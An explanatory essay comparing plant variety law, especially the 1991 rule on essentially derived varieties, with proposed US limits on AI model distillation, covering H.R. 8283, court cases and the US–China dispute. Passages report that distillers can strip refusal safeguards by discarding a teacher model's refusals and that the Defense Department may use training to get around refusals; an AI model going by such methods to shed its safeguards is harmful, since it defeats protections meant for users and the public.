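# Limiting AI Model Distillation: Lessons from Plant Variety Protection

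## How plant variety rights and model distillation work

A plant variety right gives the breeder of a new variety exclusive control, for a fixed number of years, over producing and selling the material used to propagate it. Distillation improves an AI model by training it on the outputs of another model. Plant breeders and AI developers both spend heavily on products that others can buy and study, so both fields face a similar policy question about how much a competitor may carry over into a rival product. Plant breeders have had an international rule on this since 1991, which covers varieties "essentially derived" from a protected one. The United States government and several American AI companies now want limits on distillation, but they have no settled rule to apply.

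### Plant varieties and the breeder's right

A variety is a narrower group than a species, as Gala is a variety of the apple species. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, 2024) describes a variety as a group of plants selected from one species that share certain characteristics. Under the legal definition in UPOV's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991), those characteristics must also result from a given genotype (the plant's genetic make-up), at least one of them must distinguish the group from every other, and the group must be suitable for propagating unchanged.

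Developing a plant variety takes years and a good deal of money, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Plant Breeders' Rights*, but anyone can then multiply the plant by taking a cutting or saving a seed. A group of states agreed the UPOV treaty in 1961 to deal with this problem by giving breeders a right over their varieties. Its members have revised the treaty several times, most recently in 1991.

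To obtain the right, a breeder applies to a national authority, which examines the variety against four conditions. The variety must be new, so the breeder must not have sold it more than a year before applying in the country of application, or more than four years before applying elsewhere (six for trees and vines). It must be distinct, meaning clearly distinguishable from any other variety that is common knowledge on the filing date. It must be uniform, meaning its plants are sufficiently alike in their relevant characteristics, allowing for the variation that normally results from how they reproduce. It must also be stable, meaning those characteristics stay the same after repeated propagation. The authority may grow the variety itself to check, or rely on trials already carried out. None of these conditions depends on how the breeder developed the variety or whose plants were used.

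Once the authority grants the right, other people need the holder's permission to produce the variety's propagating material (seed, cuttings, budwood), prepare it for planting, sell it, export or import it, or stock it for any of these purposes. The right also covers harvested fruit or flowers, but only if they come from unauthorised propagating material and the holder had no reasonable opportunity to act earlier. The treaty sets a minimum term of 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines. Member states may set longer terms, and British law gives 25 years for most varieties.

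The breeder's exemption is a large exception to plant variety rights. It lets anyone use a protected variety to breed other varieties without permission or payment, and member states cannot remove it. A wheat breeder can buy a competitor's protected seed, cross it with a line of their own, select among the offspring for several years and sell the result. The exemption exists because new varieties, as Bird & Bird put it, always derive from earlier ones.

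### The gap before 1991

The exemption is older than the 1991 Act. UPOV's *Basic Proposal for a New Act of the International Convention* (1990), the draft that delegates took into the revision conference, traces it to a clause of the 1978 text. According to an account of the rules on the seed-industry site SeedQuest, the 1978 text let breeders create and market new varieties bred from a protected one without permission. They needed permission only if commercial production of the new variety required repeated use of the protected one, as with a hybrid whose parent lines a seed company must cross again every season.

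Suppose a breeder spends twelve years developing a red rose that resists mildew. A rival buys a few plants, notices a branch with slightly paler flowers, takes cuttings from it and multiplies them. The paler rose can be told apart from the red one, its plants are alike, and it stays pale across generations of cuttings. Before 1991, the rival could register it as a new variety and sell it without owing the first breeder anything, even though that breeder's work had produced almost everything that made it worth buying.

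A minor botanical difference was enough to make a variety count as distinct. It still can be, according to Seed World's *EDV Principle* (2021), because examiners require only a small minimum distance between varieties. Encyclopedia.pub describes the full exemption as an invitation to free-riding and the 1991 rule as a "fix" for it. Under that rule, anyone needs the first breeder's consent to sell a variety that comes predominantly from one initial variety and keeps its essential characteristics. The rival in the example may still breed the paler rose but now needs permission to sell it.

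### What distillation is

A company has a small language model that is poor at school algebra. Its engineers write 10,000 algebra problems and send each one to a larger and stronger model, the teacher, which returns a worked solution. The engineers discard the wrong solutions and train the small model, the student, on the remaining problems and their solutions. For each problem, the training program goes through the teacher's solution one piece of text at a time. It calculates the probability that the student assigns to each piece and adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. After enough training, the student can solve algebra problems that were not among the 10,000. The engineers do this using only the teacher's text, without access to its internal workings.

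Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Engineers trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible answers, as well as on the right answer. If a teacher gives a photograph a 70 percent chance of being a wolf, 28 percent a husky and 2 percent a truck, the student can learn that wolves look more like huskies than like trucks, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone. Providers of commercial language models mostly sell text, so "distillation" now usually means collecting that text as training data. Developers also want reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes using a stronger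 model to clean errors out of a training set and to grade the student's attempts while it learns.

A distillation project may need little material. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

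That project involved both fine-tuning and distillation. Alibaba publishes the weights of that Qwen model, meaning the file of its parameters, so the researchers could download it and continue its training, which is fine-tuning. They used only o1's answers, not its weights, which is distillation. Someone who steals weights has to get into a company's systems and copy a file that Toner puts at several terabytes for today's leading models, but then has the whole model, with all its capabilities. Distillation doesn't give a developer the whole model. It lets them speed up or skip some stages of training, but they still need a model to train and the computing power to train it.

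Distillation is common, and the companies that complain about it practise it themselves. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academic researchers routinely distil commercial models. OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites this remark as evidence that distillation is ordinary practice.

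Distillation is not illegal in itself either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of model outputs to build competing systems, and a customer who ignores those terms breaks a contract. Sokhansanj finds copyright, patent and trade secret law each poorly suited to the copying of ordinary outputs. Sokhansanj thinks distillers most clearly break the law when they use unlawful means, such as false identities, to get around a provider's access controls.

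### The dispute between the United States and China

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. In passages that Asia Times quotes, Kratsios wrote that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals but appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He committed the administration to share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defence with them, and "explore" measures to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these commitments directly restricts anyone. A bill then before Congress, H.R. 8283, would authorise sanctions.

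Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a vital part of the open AI ecosystem. The administration maintained this position in July, defending models with openly published weights while accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The accusation became much more specific on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies listed the American models that each company had targeted since late 2024, and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.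 They also argued that DeepSeek's widely reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, falls short of alleging that the government directed them.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter and "essentially a neutral technical means" that American firms use too, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if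 Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

Both governments therefore accept the technique. The United States objects to its scale, the use of disguised accounts and the building of rival models, while China's reply mainly addresses the technique itself. Chinese regulators were slightly more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, the regulators said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they promised nothing concrete.

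### How much distillation explains

The same Reuters investigation, published on 17 November, is the broadest public look at distillation in China. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. They found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, and that companies were writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the training material. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

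Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation mattered. The US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations, cited in AsiaOne, said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that many Chinese teams train on American models' outputs, but not how much capability those outputs added. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had told the Senate in April that distillation surely helped but was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor.

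Properly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Outsiders also lack the data and the starting model. CNAS acknowledges this difficulty but still concludes that the effect is large, partly on the ground that well-run firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to take the trouble to distill models for no benefit. It is fair to infer some benefit from this, but it does not show that distillation matters more than the other factors.

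The most recent evidence on how much distillation matters comes from Z.AI, which missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, distillation mattered enough that restricting it helped delay a leading Chinese model. But this is one person's account of one model, and in the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models of two to three trillion parameters.

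### Reasons for limiting it

The lost-investment argument for limiting distillation is similar to the one for protecting plant varieties. In the summary in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the three agencies argue that distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap without paying for the computing power, electricity and basic research that a leading model requires. A developer who expects rivals to sell something similar for much less has a weaker reason to pay for the next model. Sokhansanj objects that the leading companies are poorly placed to complain of free-riding because they built their own models on open-source software, published research and other people's writing. On this view, broad rights to stop others from learning from those models would concentrate the industry in a few companies.

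A second concern is military. CNAS reports that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and that an army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the feared route as a cascade, in which a few laboratories extract capabilities, others pick them up from published weights and techniques, and the armed forces then adopt them. The reports establish that the Chinese military uses these models, but not how much of the models' ability came from distilling American models. In an interview with the state-run Global Times, Beijing researcher Liu Wei accused Washington of habitually conflating commercial competition with national security (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).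 Plant variety law doesn't help with the military concern, because the royalty that usually satisfies a breeder whose variety a rival has reworked would not satisfy a government worried about cyberattacks.

American developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a weapon. Kratsios warned in NSTM-4 that distillation allows foreign actors to strip such safeguards from the models they produce. The people who build the student choose which of the teacher's answers to keep. If they keep the useful ones and discard the refusals, the student gains the skill, but its training data contains no examples of refusing to use it. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, or whether it adds much to what people can already do with freely available models. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study both questions before Congress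 adopts stronger measures.

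## Whether to forbid the copying or the product made from it

Legislators can limit copying by forbidding people to use someone else's product to develop their own, or by allowing that use and restricting the sale of the result. Plant variety law lets breeders develop new varieties from a protected one and restricts the sale only of those essentially derived from it. Limits on distillation mostly forbid the use itself. A customer who collects a model's answers to train a competing model breaks the provider's terms even if the new model turns out useless or quite unlike the original.

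### What the accuser has to prove

A breeder who relies on the 1991 rule must prove that they hold a right in the initial variety, that the accused variety is essentially derived from it, and that the rival is selling the accused variety without consent. The rule applies whether the rival bought the plants or stole cuttings. The breeder can also easily obtain the main evidence, because the accused variety is on sale.

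To enforce a ban on collecting outputs, a provider has to show who sent the queries, which rule or access control they broke, and usually that they meant to train a model. Much of this evidence is in the provider's own account records, and it doesn't need to examine the student model. But the records don't show what happened to the outputs after they left the provider's servers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) describes a hypothetical defendant who says it used the teacher's answers only to check its own model's work. Checking and training both involve large batches of structured queries, so the plaintiff would have to prove that the answers went into a training set and not a benchmark. Musk gave a similar explanation in court, testifying that it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI".

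A ban on the act of copying also does not easily reach people who never queried the teacher model. Tishler describes a start-up that builds its product on a freely downloadable model and later learns that the model's makers had distilled it in breach of a provider's terms. A restriction on derived products would apply to the start-up even though it made no queries and agreed to no terms, just as one applies to a nursery that sells an essentially derived rose bred by someone else. But such a restriction would also expose honest developers. A company that independently built a similar model could be accused because of the resemblance, whereas under a ban on the act the provider would find no queries to complain of.

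A restriction on copying can also be enforced earlier, because a provider can act on suspicious queries the day they arrive. A restriction on the product can be enforced only once the product exists, and if the distiller publishes the student's weights, thousands of people may have copies before anyone has tested the model.

### The existing legal grounds against distillation

Contract is the provider's most direct ground for a claim. The provider has to show that the customer accepted terms against building rival models and broke them, and it must also prove its loss to get damages. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so a laboratory that buys the model's answers from one of the provider's customers has made no promise to the provider. If customers signed up under false names, the provider must first find out who they were.

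Trade secret law can apply to strangers as well as customers. Under American federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Tishler thinks the weights and training methods of a leading model easily fit this definition. But a distiller takes only the model's answers, which the provider sends to anyone who pays. The law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret, so a company may buy a competitor's machine, take it apart and build its own. A distiller can argue that it did the same when it paid for access, studied how the model behaved and built its own model.

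Providers reply that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, and that the owner chose to offer only controlled access to it, unlike a manufacturer who sells the whole machine. They also argue that a customer who agreed not to train a rival model has given up an ordinary buyer's freedom to reverse engineer the product. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation, and knows of no published decision that directly addresses it.

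The nearest precedent Tishler finds is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to take more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because the bot had collected far more than a person could. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. The number of queries is comparable, since Anthropic has alleged 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The secret is harder to match, because Compulife's was a database that contained the quotes, while a distiller's answers contain no part of the teacher's weights. A court would have to accept that the ability to write such answers is itself the secret.

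Whether computer-access law applies to distillation depends on how the distiller gained access to the model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. On that reasoning, the Act is a poor fit for a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a model on the answers, but a better fit where a provider has blocked a company and the company returns under false names. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado judges that neither this Act nor trade secret law is likely to be effective against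 coordinated extraction by groups linked to a foreign state.

Copyright may not protect a model's answers, because American copyright requires a human author, as the appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). If anyone does have a claim, it is the customer, perhaps because their instructions heavily shaped the text, and OpenAI's terms assign the company's rights in the output to the customer. Copyright also protects only the wording of a text, not its ideas or methods, so a student model can learn to solve equations from a teacher model's worked solutions without repeating any of their sentences.

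### What H.R. 8283 would forbid

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. It is a rule against the act. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", where the querying does any one of the following:

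- gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private, governs access by contract and allows access only through an interface the owner controls. The owner must be a United States person. The definition of an attack sets no minimum number of queries and requires no comparison between the teacher and student models.

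Since a distiller is unlikely to announce its purpose, the bill lets officials infer it from "the totality of circumstances". It names four circumstances: the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries; their concentration on particular capabilities; the coordinated use of several accounts; and querying that matches the development timeline of another model. Suppose 300 accounts opened in the same week send a provider mostly competition mathematics, all in one template, and a company releases a strong mathematics model two months later. If officials had linked the accounts to that company, they could reasonably infer what the queries were for. They would still have to show one of the three kinds of wrongdoing.

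None of the four circumstances shows that anyone trained on the answers. A company comparing its unreleased model with its rivals' would also send large, structured batches of questions shortly before a launch. Arguing that it was only testing might not help such a company much under this bill, because "develop" and "improve" are broad terms and developers test models to improve them.

The exclusion for authorised training in H.R. 8283 covers anyone who complies with the model's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express consent. The bill's opening declarations call such training a legitimate research method. The exclusion gives a much weaker freedom than the breeder's exemption, which no breeder can withdraw from a competitor. Each model owner decides what counts as authorised and can change that by rewriting its terms.

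The bill applies only to foreigners. It covers people and companies based in China or Russia, those in certain other countries that the Secretary of State may designate, and any other foreign person who carries out or attempts an attack. A London start-up that broke Anthropic's terms could therefore be covered, as DeepSeek could, but xAI, which Musk says distilled OpenAI's models, could not. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around a provider's location restrictions, except for services that only help people in those countries use the internet freely.

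Model owners would gain no right to sue. The Secretary of State would decide within 180 days which entities had carried out attacks and publish their names. The government could then restrict their trade or block their assets. The bill sets no standard of proof for these decisions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in April by 43 votes to 0 (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on the bill-tracking site The Lobby), as part of a package of export-control bills (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*). In June Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment to another bill. This version has the same definition of an attack but gives the State Department's duties to the Commerce Department (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The measure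 was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If this Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Members of both parties have meanwhile proposed something milder, a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation (Johnson, October 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

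Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but wants four changes. The most important concerns the bill's reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and may prohibit harmless conduct. Maldonado would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The narrower offence would be nearly as effective against the campaigns American officials have described, which depended on disguised accounts. It would not cover a foreign company that distilled a model under its own name in breach of contract, but the provider could identify and sue that company.

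Maldonado expects officials to rely largely on what AI companies tell them, and also wants a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, with classified sources protected. The bill should expressly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. The government should also explain how its own AI development fits the rules it would impose on others, because the Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions and may be tempted to use training to get around models' refusals.

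### How plant breeders forbid the act as well

Seed companies supplement plant variety rights with licences and utility patents. Pioneer Hi-Bred, a large American maize breeder, printed a licence on its seed bags that allowed the buyer to grow grain or forage but prohibited using the seed to develop a different variety. AI providers set much the same terms, allowing customers to use the product but not to make a competitor from it. The Supreme Court described Pioneer's licence in *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* (2001) and confirmed that utility patents can cover plants. A utility patent is harder to get than a plant variety right because the plant must meet the usual tests for an invention. But it has no breeder's exemption, so crossing a patented maize line can infringe the patent even if the breeder throws the offspring away.

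Pioneer also used trade secret law, in a case that shows how to prove copying that nobody saw. Hybrid maize comes from crossing two inbred parent lines. Pioneer sold the hybrids but kept the parents secret with coded bags, unlabelled fields and contracts with its growers. One of these lines, H3H, was a parent of Pioneer 3780, the company's best-selling hybrid for several years. In the 1980s a competitor, Holden Foundation Seeds, had great success with three parent lines of its own, LH38, LH39 and LH40. Pioneer alleged that Holden had bred them from H3H or a closely related line. The Eighth Circuit upheld a finding for Pioneer and an award of $46.7 million in *Pioneer Hi-Bred International v. Holden Foundation Seeds* (1994).

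Holden said its lines came from an earlier line of its own, L120. The trial judge made the company commit to that account early so that it could not change it to fit the test results. Holden had thrown away all its L120 seed two years before Pioneer sued, so the experts had to infer L120's genetic makeup from the pedigree Holden supplied. According to the pedigree, Holden had crossed a disease-resistant plant with a public line called Oh43, then crossed the offspring back to Oh43 at least five times before selecting L120. Each of these backcrosses halves the expected share of genes from the disease-resistant plant. After *n* backcrosses the share is (1/2)<sup>*n*+1</sup>, which is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, after five, so L120 should have been more than 98 percent Oh43.

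The laboratory tests did not fit Holden's account. Electrophoresis separates a plant's enzymes to show which versions of certain genes it carries. At one position, LH38 had a version that its other parent lacked, so that version should have come from L120, but Oh43 had a different one there. The court's expert called Holden's account possible but highly unlikely. A second laboratory method, which examined different proteins, showed two features in LH39 that Oh43 lacked. The judge found "pluses and minuses for each litigant" in three seasons of growing the plants side by side. Holden replied that contamination, mutation or leftover variation could explain the laboratory results. One of Pioneer's experts put the chance that Holden had developed L120 independently at about one in a trillion.

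The laboratory tests could only rule out possible parents, not prove that H3H was one. They did not rule out H3H, but they cast doubt on L120. The appeals court held that the results together were enough to show that Holden's lines more likely than not came from Pioneer's.

Pioneer still had to show that Holden obtained the material improperly, and it had no direct evidence of that. The court called the issue close. It relied on Holden's poor records, the discarded seed, and testimony from Holden's retired founder, who admitted searching friendly farms for stray plants of Pioneer's parent lines and getting several that way. Holden argued that anyone might have found H3H among the grain Pioneer sold to elevators. The argument failed partly because Holden had never claimed to have found it there.

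So Pioneer proved the taking largely by testing the product, and model owners could try the same when their account records aren't enough. They would start from a weaker position, because the maize experts knew that a plant inherits each gene from one parent or the other, and nothing so definite links a student model's weights to its teacher's. But a developer that had deleted its training data would be in much the same position as Holden without its L120 seed.

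A more recent case concerned seed that the public was entitled to obtain. An inventor who patents a plant may have to deposit seed with a public collection, because a written description isn't always enough for others to make the plant. Corteva, which now owns Pioneer, deposited seed with the American Type Culture Collection. The gene-editing company Inari ordered samples more than 200 times under contracts that prohibited commercial use and transfer. According to MLex (2026), Corteva alleged that Inari shipped the material abroad, then sequenced, propagated and edited it to develop competing products. Inari (2026) replied that it had bought the samples properly and that the case was about "competition, not theft".

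On 21 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware distinguished access to deposited seed from its use in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc*. The judge compared studying the seed to reading the written part of a patent, and held that the public may do whatever is needed to "read" the seed. Other acts are subject to ordinary contract and patent law. The rule that deposits must be available to the public therefore did not cancel the contractual ban on commercial use. A jury would have to decide whether Inari had gone beyond reading the seed.

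The companies settled three days into the trial, so no jury answered the question (Law360, *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*). The terms are confidential, but Martin (2026), in *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement*, says Inari agreed to destroy the Corteva-linked material it got from seed depositories and the related material it had developed from that. Inari will also transfer its intellectual property in edited versions of Corteva's genetically modified traits, and the two companies plan to negotiate licences. The ruling is useful to AI providers who say that selling access does not permit every use. But Corteva had to give the public something to study in return for its patents, and the owner of a closed model has made no such disclosure.

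### What the restriction is for

Plant variety rights reward breeders while still letting others use their plants to breed new varieties, and once the term ends, anyone may multiply and sell the variety itself. If a breeder develops a rust-resistant wheat, the law has worked well when other companies have bred the resistance into their own wheat and the breeder has earned enough to keep breeding.

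A similar spread would mean that the American measures against distillation had failed. FDD Action (2026), which endorses H.R. 8283, says the bill closes a loophole in the export controls on AI chips, because a Chinese company that can't get the chips to develop a capability may be able to distil it. The bill doesn't entitle foreign companies to a licence or set a date on which the teacher's outputs become free to use. Its sponsors want to delay rivals in reaching the same capability, which a royalty would not do.

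This purpose is a good reason to forbid the copying itself. If a government waits for the finished model, the weights may already be public. If the aim is to pay developers for their investment, a restriction on sale makes more sense, since those who profit have to pay and everyone else stays free to experiment. Supporters of the American measures often give both reasons. In Johnson's report, one sponsor of the October bill complains that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead, which is an argument about investment.

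Anyone proposing either kind of limit has to answer the case for free reuse, which plant breeders accepted long ago. Improvements in plants accumulate. A breeder who adds mildew resistance starts from a variety someone else bred for yield and flavour, and the next breeder starts from the resistant plant. If each needed permission from the last, an owner could refuse the competitor most likely to improve on its work. Under the breeder's exemption, each breeder gives up some control over its own results and can use everyone else's. The US Justice Department made a related argument in *Corteva v. Inari*, telling the court that public access to patented seed promotes further innovation and competition.

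The argument applies to AI models too. Suppose a university team uses a leading model's answers to train a small model that identifies crop diseases from farmers' descriptions in Swahili. The small model competes with nobody, and the leading model's provider would probably never have built it. A contract term that prohibits training any other model on the answers would forbid the project from the outset. A rule like the breeder's exemption would allow the training and require the provider's consent for release only if the small model kept too much of the leading one.

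Breeders, however, can let competitors breed from their varieties because breeding is slow. A competitor who crosses a new wheat with its own lines needs years to select and test the offspring, and the first breeder sells without that competition in the meantime. The 1991 rule dealt with shortcuts that removed this delay, such as multiplying a slightly paler branch. Distillation can also be quick. Once a developer has a base model and a set of answers, the further training may take days or weeks. A full exemption would therefore leave an AI company much less time to recover its costs than a wheat breeder has. The company may also need less time, since even a leading model can be overtaken within months by a better one developed without it.

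## What makes a plant variety essentially derived

Every new plant variety descends from older ones, so a rule that restricts the sale of derived varieties has to distinguish ordinary descendants from much closer ones. Under Article 14(5)(b) of the 1991 treaty, a variety is essentially derived if it comes predominantly from one initial variety, differs clearly from it, and still matches it in its essential characteristics, apart from differences that result from the act of derivation. If a clearly different variety fails either of the other two conditions, its breeder can normally sell it without the first breeder's consent.

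### The three conditions

Predominant derivation concerns where a variety's genes came from. According to UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), the new variety must keep almost all of the initial variety's genome, more than normal crossing and selection would leave. Suppose a breeder crosses a protected wheat with an unrelated one that resists rust. The offspring get half their genes from each parent, so a variety selected from them is not predominantly derived from either. If the breeder instead crosses the offspring back to the protected wheat six times, keeping only rust-resistant plants each time, the resulting variety is predominantly derived from the protected wheat. The expected share of its genes from that wheat is about 99.2 percent, because each cross back halves the other parent's expected share, as in Holden's maize pedigree.

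High similarity does not prove that one variety was derived from another. Two plants grown from the same cross may be very alike, although neither descends from the other. Similarity can also result from convergent breeding. If two companies breed from the same pool of maize and both select for early ripening, short stems and easy machine harvesting, they may end up with similar varieties even if neither used the other's.

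The derived variety must also be clearly distinguishable from the initial one, by the same standard as any other new variety. Overdijk (2013), in *Essentially Derived Varieties*, describes a Dutch dispute over freesias in which a variety called Mercurius matched the older Ricastor in 38 of 39 characteristics but had a slightly rougher stem. That difference was just enough to make Mercurius a separate variety. Without it, the seller would have infringed the ordinary right in Ricastor regardless of how Mercurius had originated.

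The last condition compares the plants' essential characteristics. UPOV describes these as fundamental to the variety as a whole. They contribute to its main features, performance or value, and matter to someone who grows, trades or uses it. They may or may not be the ones examiners use to test distinctness, and they can change over time. In *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (Mellor, 2026), an English judgment about mandarins, the supermarket's lawyers suggested that petal colour is likely to be essential in an ornamental rose but not in a carrot. They also imagined a rival who takes a crisp, juicy apple variety and introduces a mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf. The rival's tree would be distinct because of the spot but would bear the same apples.

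The difficulty comes from two phrases in the definition. The conformity condition ignores differences that result from the act of derivation. The condition on predominant derivation has no such exception, and requires the new variety to come from the initial one "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics". Suppose radiation turns a red rose white. The conformity condition ignores the change of colour, but the white rose may fail the condition on predominant derivation because it has not retained the red petals.

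Participants at UPOV's *Seminar on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013) argued over this point using a picture of a red flower and a green one. Gert Würtenberger, a German lawyer, thought it would be hard to call the green flower essentially derived under the law as it stood. Edgar Krieger, secretary general of CIOPORA, an association of fruit and ornamental plant breeders, disagreed. He said that if the flowers had ten differences and all ten resulted from the act of derivation, a court should disregard them all.

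Each reading makes some of the treaty's words pointless. A mutant differs from its parent only through the act of derivation, so on Krieger's reading every distinct mutant is essentially derived, and it doesn't matter which characteristics are essential. On the other reading, a derived variety must retain every essential characteristic, which leaves little for the exception to cover.

Legislators have dealt with the conflict differently. Britain copied the treaty's wording, while the European Union left the "retaining" phrase out of its regulation. The Dutch also left it out of their national law because they considered it an unnecessary and confusing duplication. Australia kept a requirement to retain the essential characteristics and added that the new variety must not have any important features, as distinct from cosmetic ones, that set it apart.

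### The change of guidance in 2023

UPOV issued guidance on the definition in 2009, 2017 and October 2023, but the guidance does not bind member states. The 2017 notes repeated a statement from an early UPOV discussion paper that the differences resulting from derivation "should be one or very few". A breeder whose mutant had half a dozen new features could therefore argue that it was not essentially derived.

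CIOPORA campaigned to have the notes reopened. Its members often spend up to 20 years breeding a new fruit or flower, and a grower may then find a mutant of it in a field. In Seed World's *Why Horticultural Breeders Need UPOV to Reopen its Explanatory Notes on EDV* (2019), the association warned that a narrow understanding of essential derivation could gradually eradicate breeders' rights. UPOV held a seminar on the question that October. In its summary, UPOV accepted that the guidance did not reflect breeders' understanding of the concept, and that newer techniques had made it faster and cheaper to derive one variety from another.

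The 2023 notes dropped the "one or very few" limit and advise that the treaty allows any number of differences, including differences in essential characteristics. UPOV also now treats any variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, as predominantly derived. Someone who edits a protected tomato can't dispute this under the guidance, however many genes the edits changed. Where a variety has two or more parents, UPOV suggests that crop-specific thresholds of genetic similarity might be used to decide whether it is predominantly derived. Breeders welcomed the notes, which took four years of debate, according to HortiDaily's *Breeders welcome the adoption of the new Explanatory Notes*.

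Others had argued for a narrower rule. The International Seed Federation's arbitration rules, as Overdijk described them in 2013, covered only varieties that differed from the initial variety in one or a few simply inherited characteristics. Roberto Manno, an Italian lawyer whose 2019 white paper Mellor summarises, objected to extending the first breeder's rights to a new variety regardless of how many new characteristics it had, which he thought went far beyond what the treaty's drafters intended. During the review, Jeff Haynes, the acting head of the US Plant Variety Protection Office, told Seed World that his office wanted UPOV to restore a statement missing from the notes and clear up confusion over a supposed distinction between essential and non-essential characteristics.

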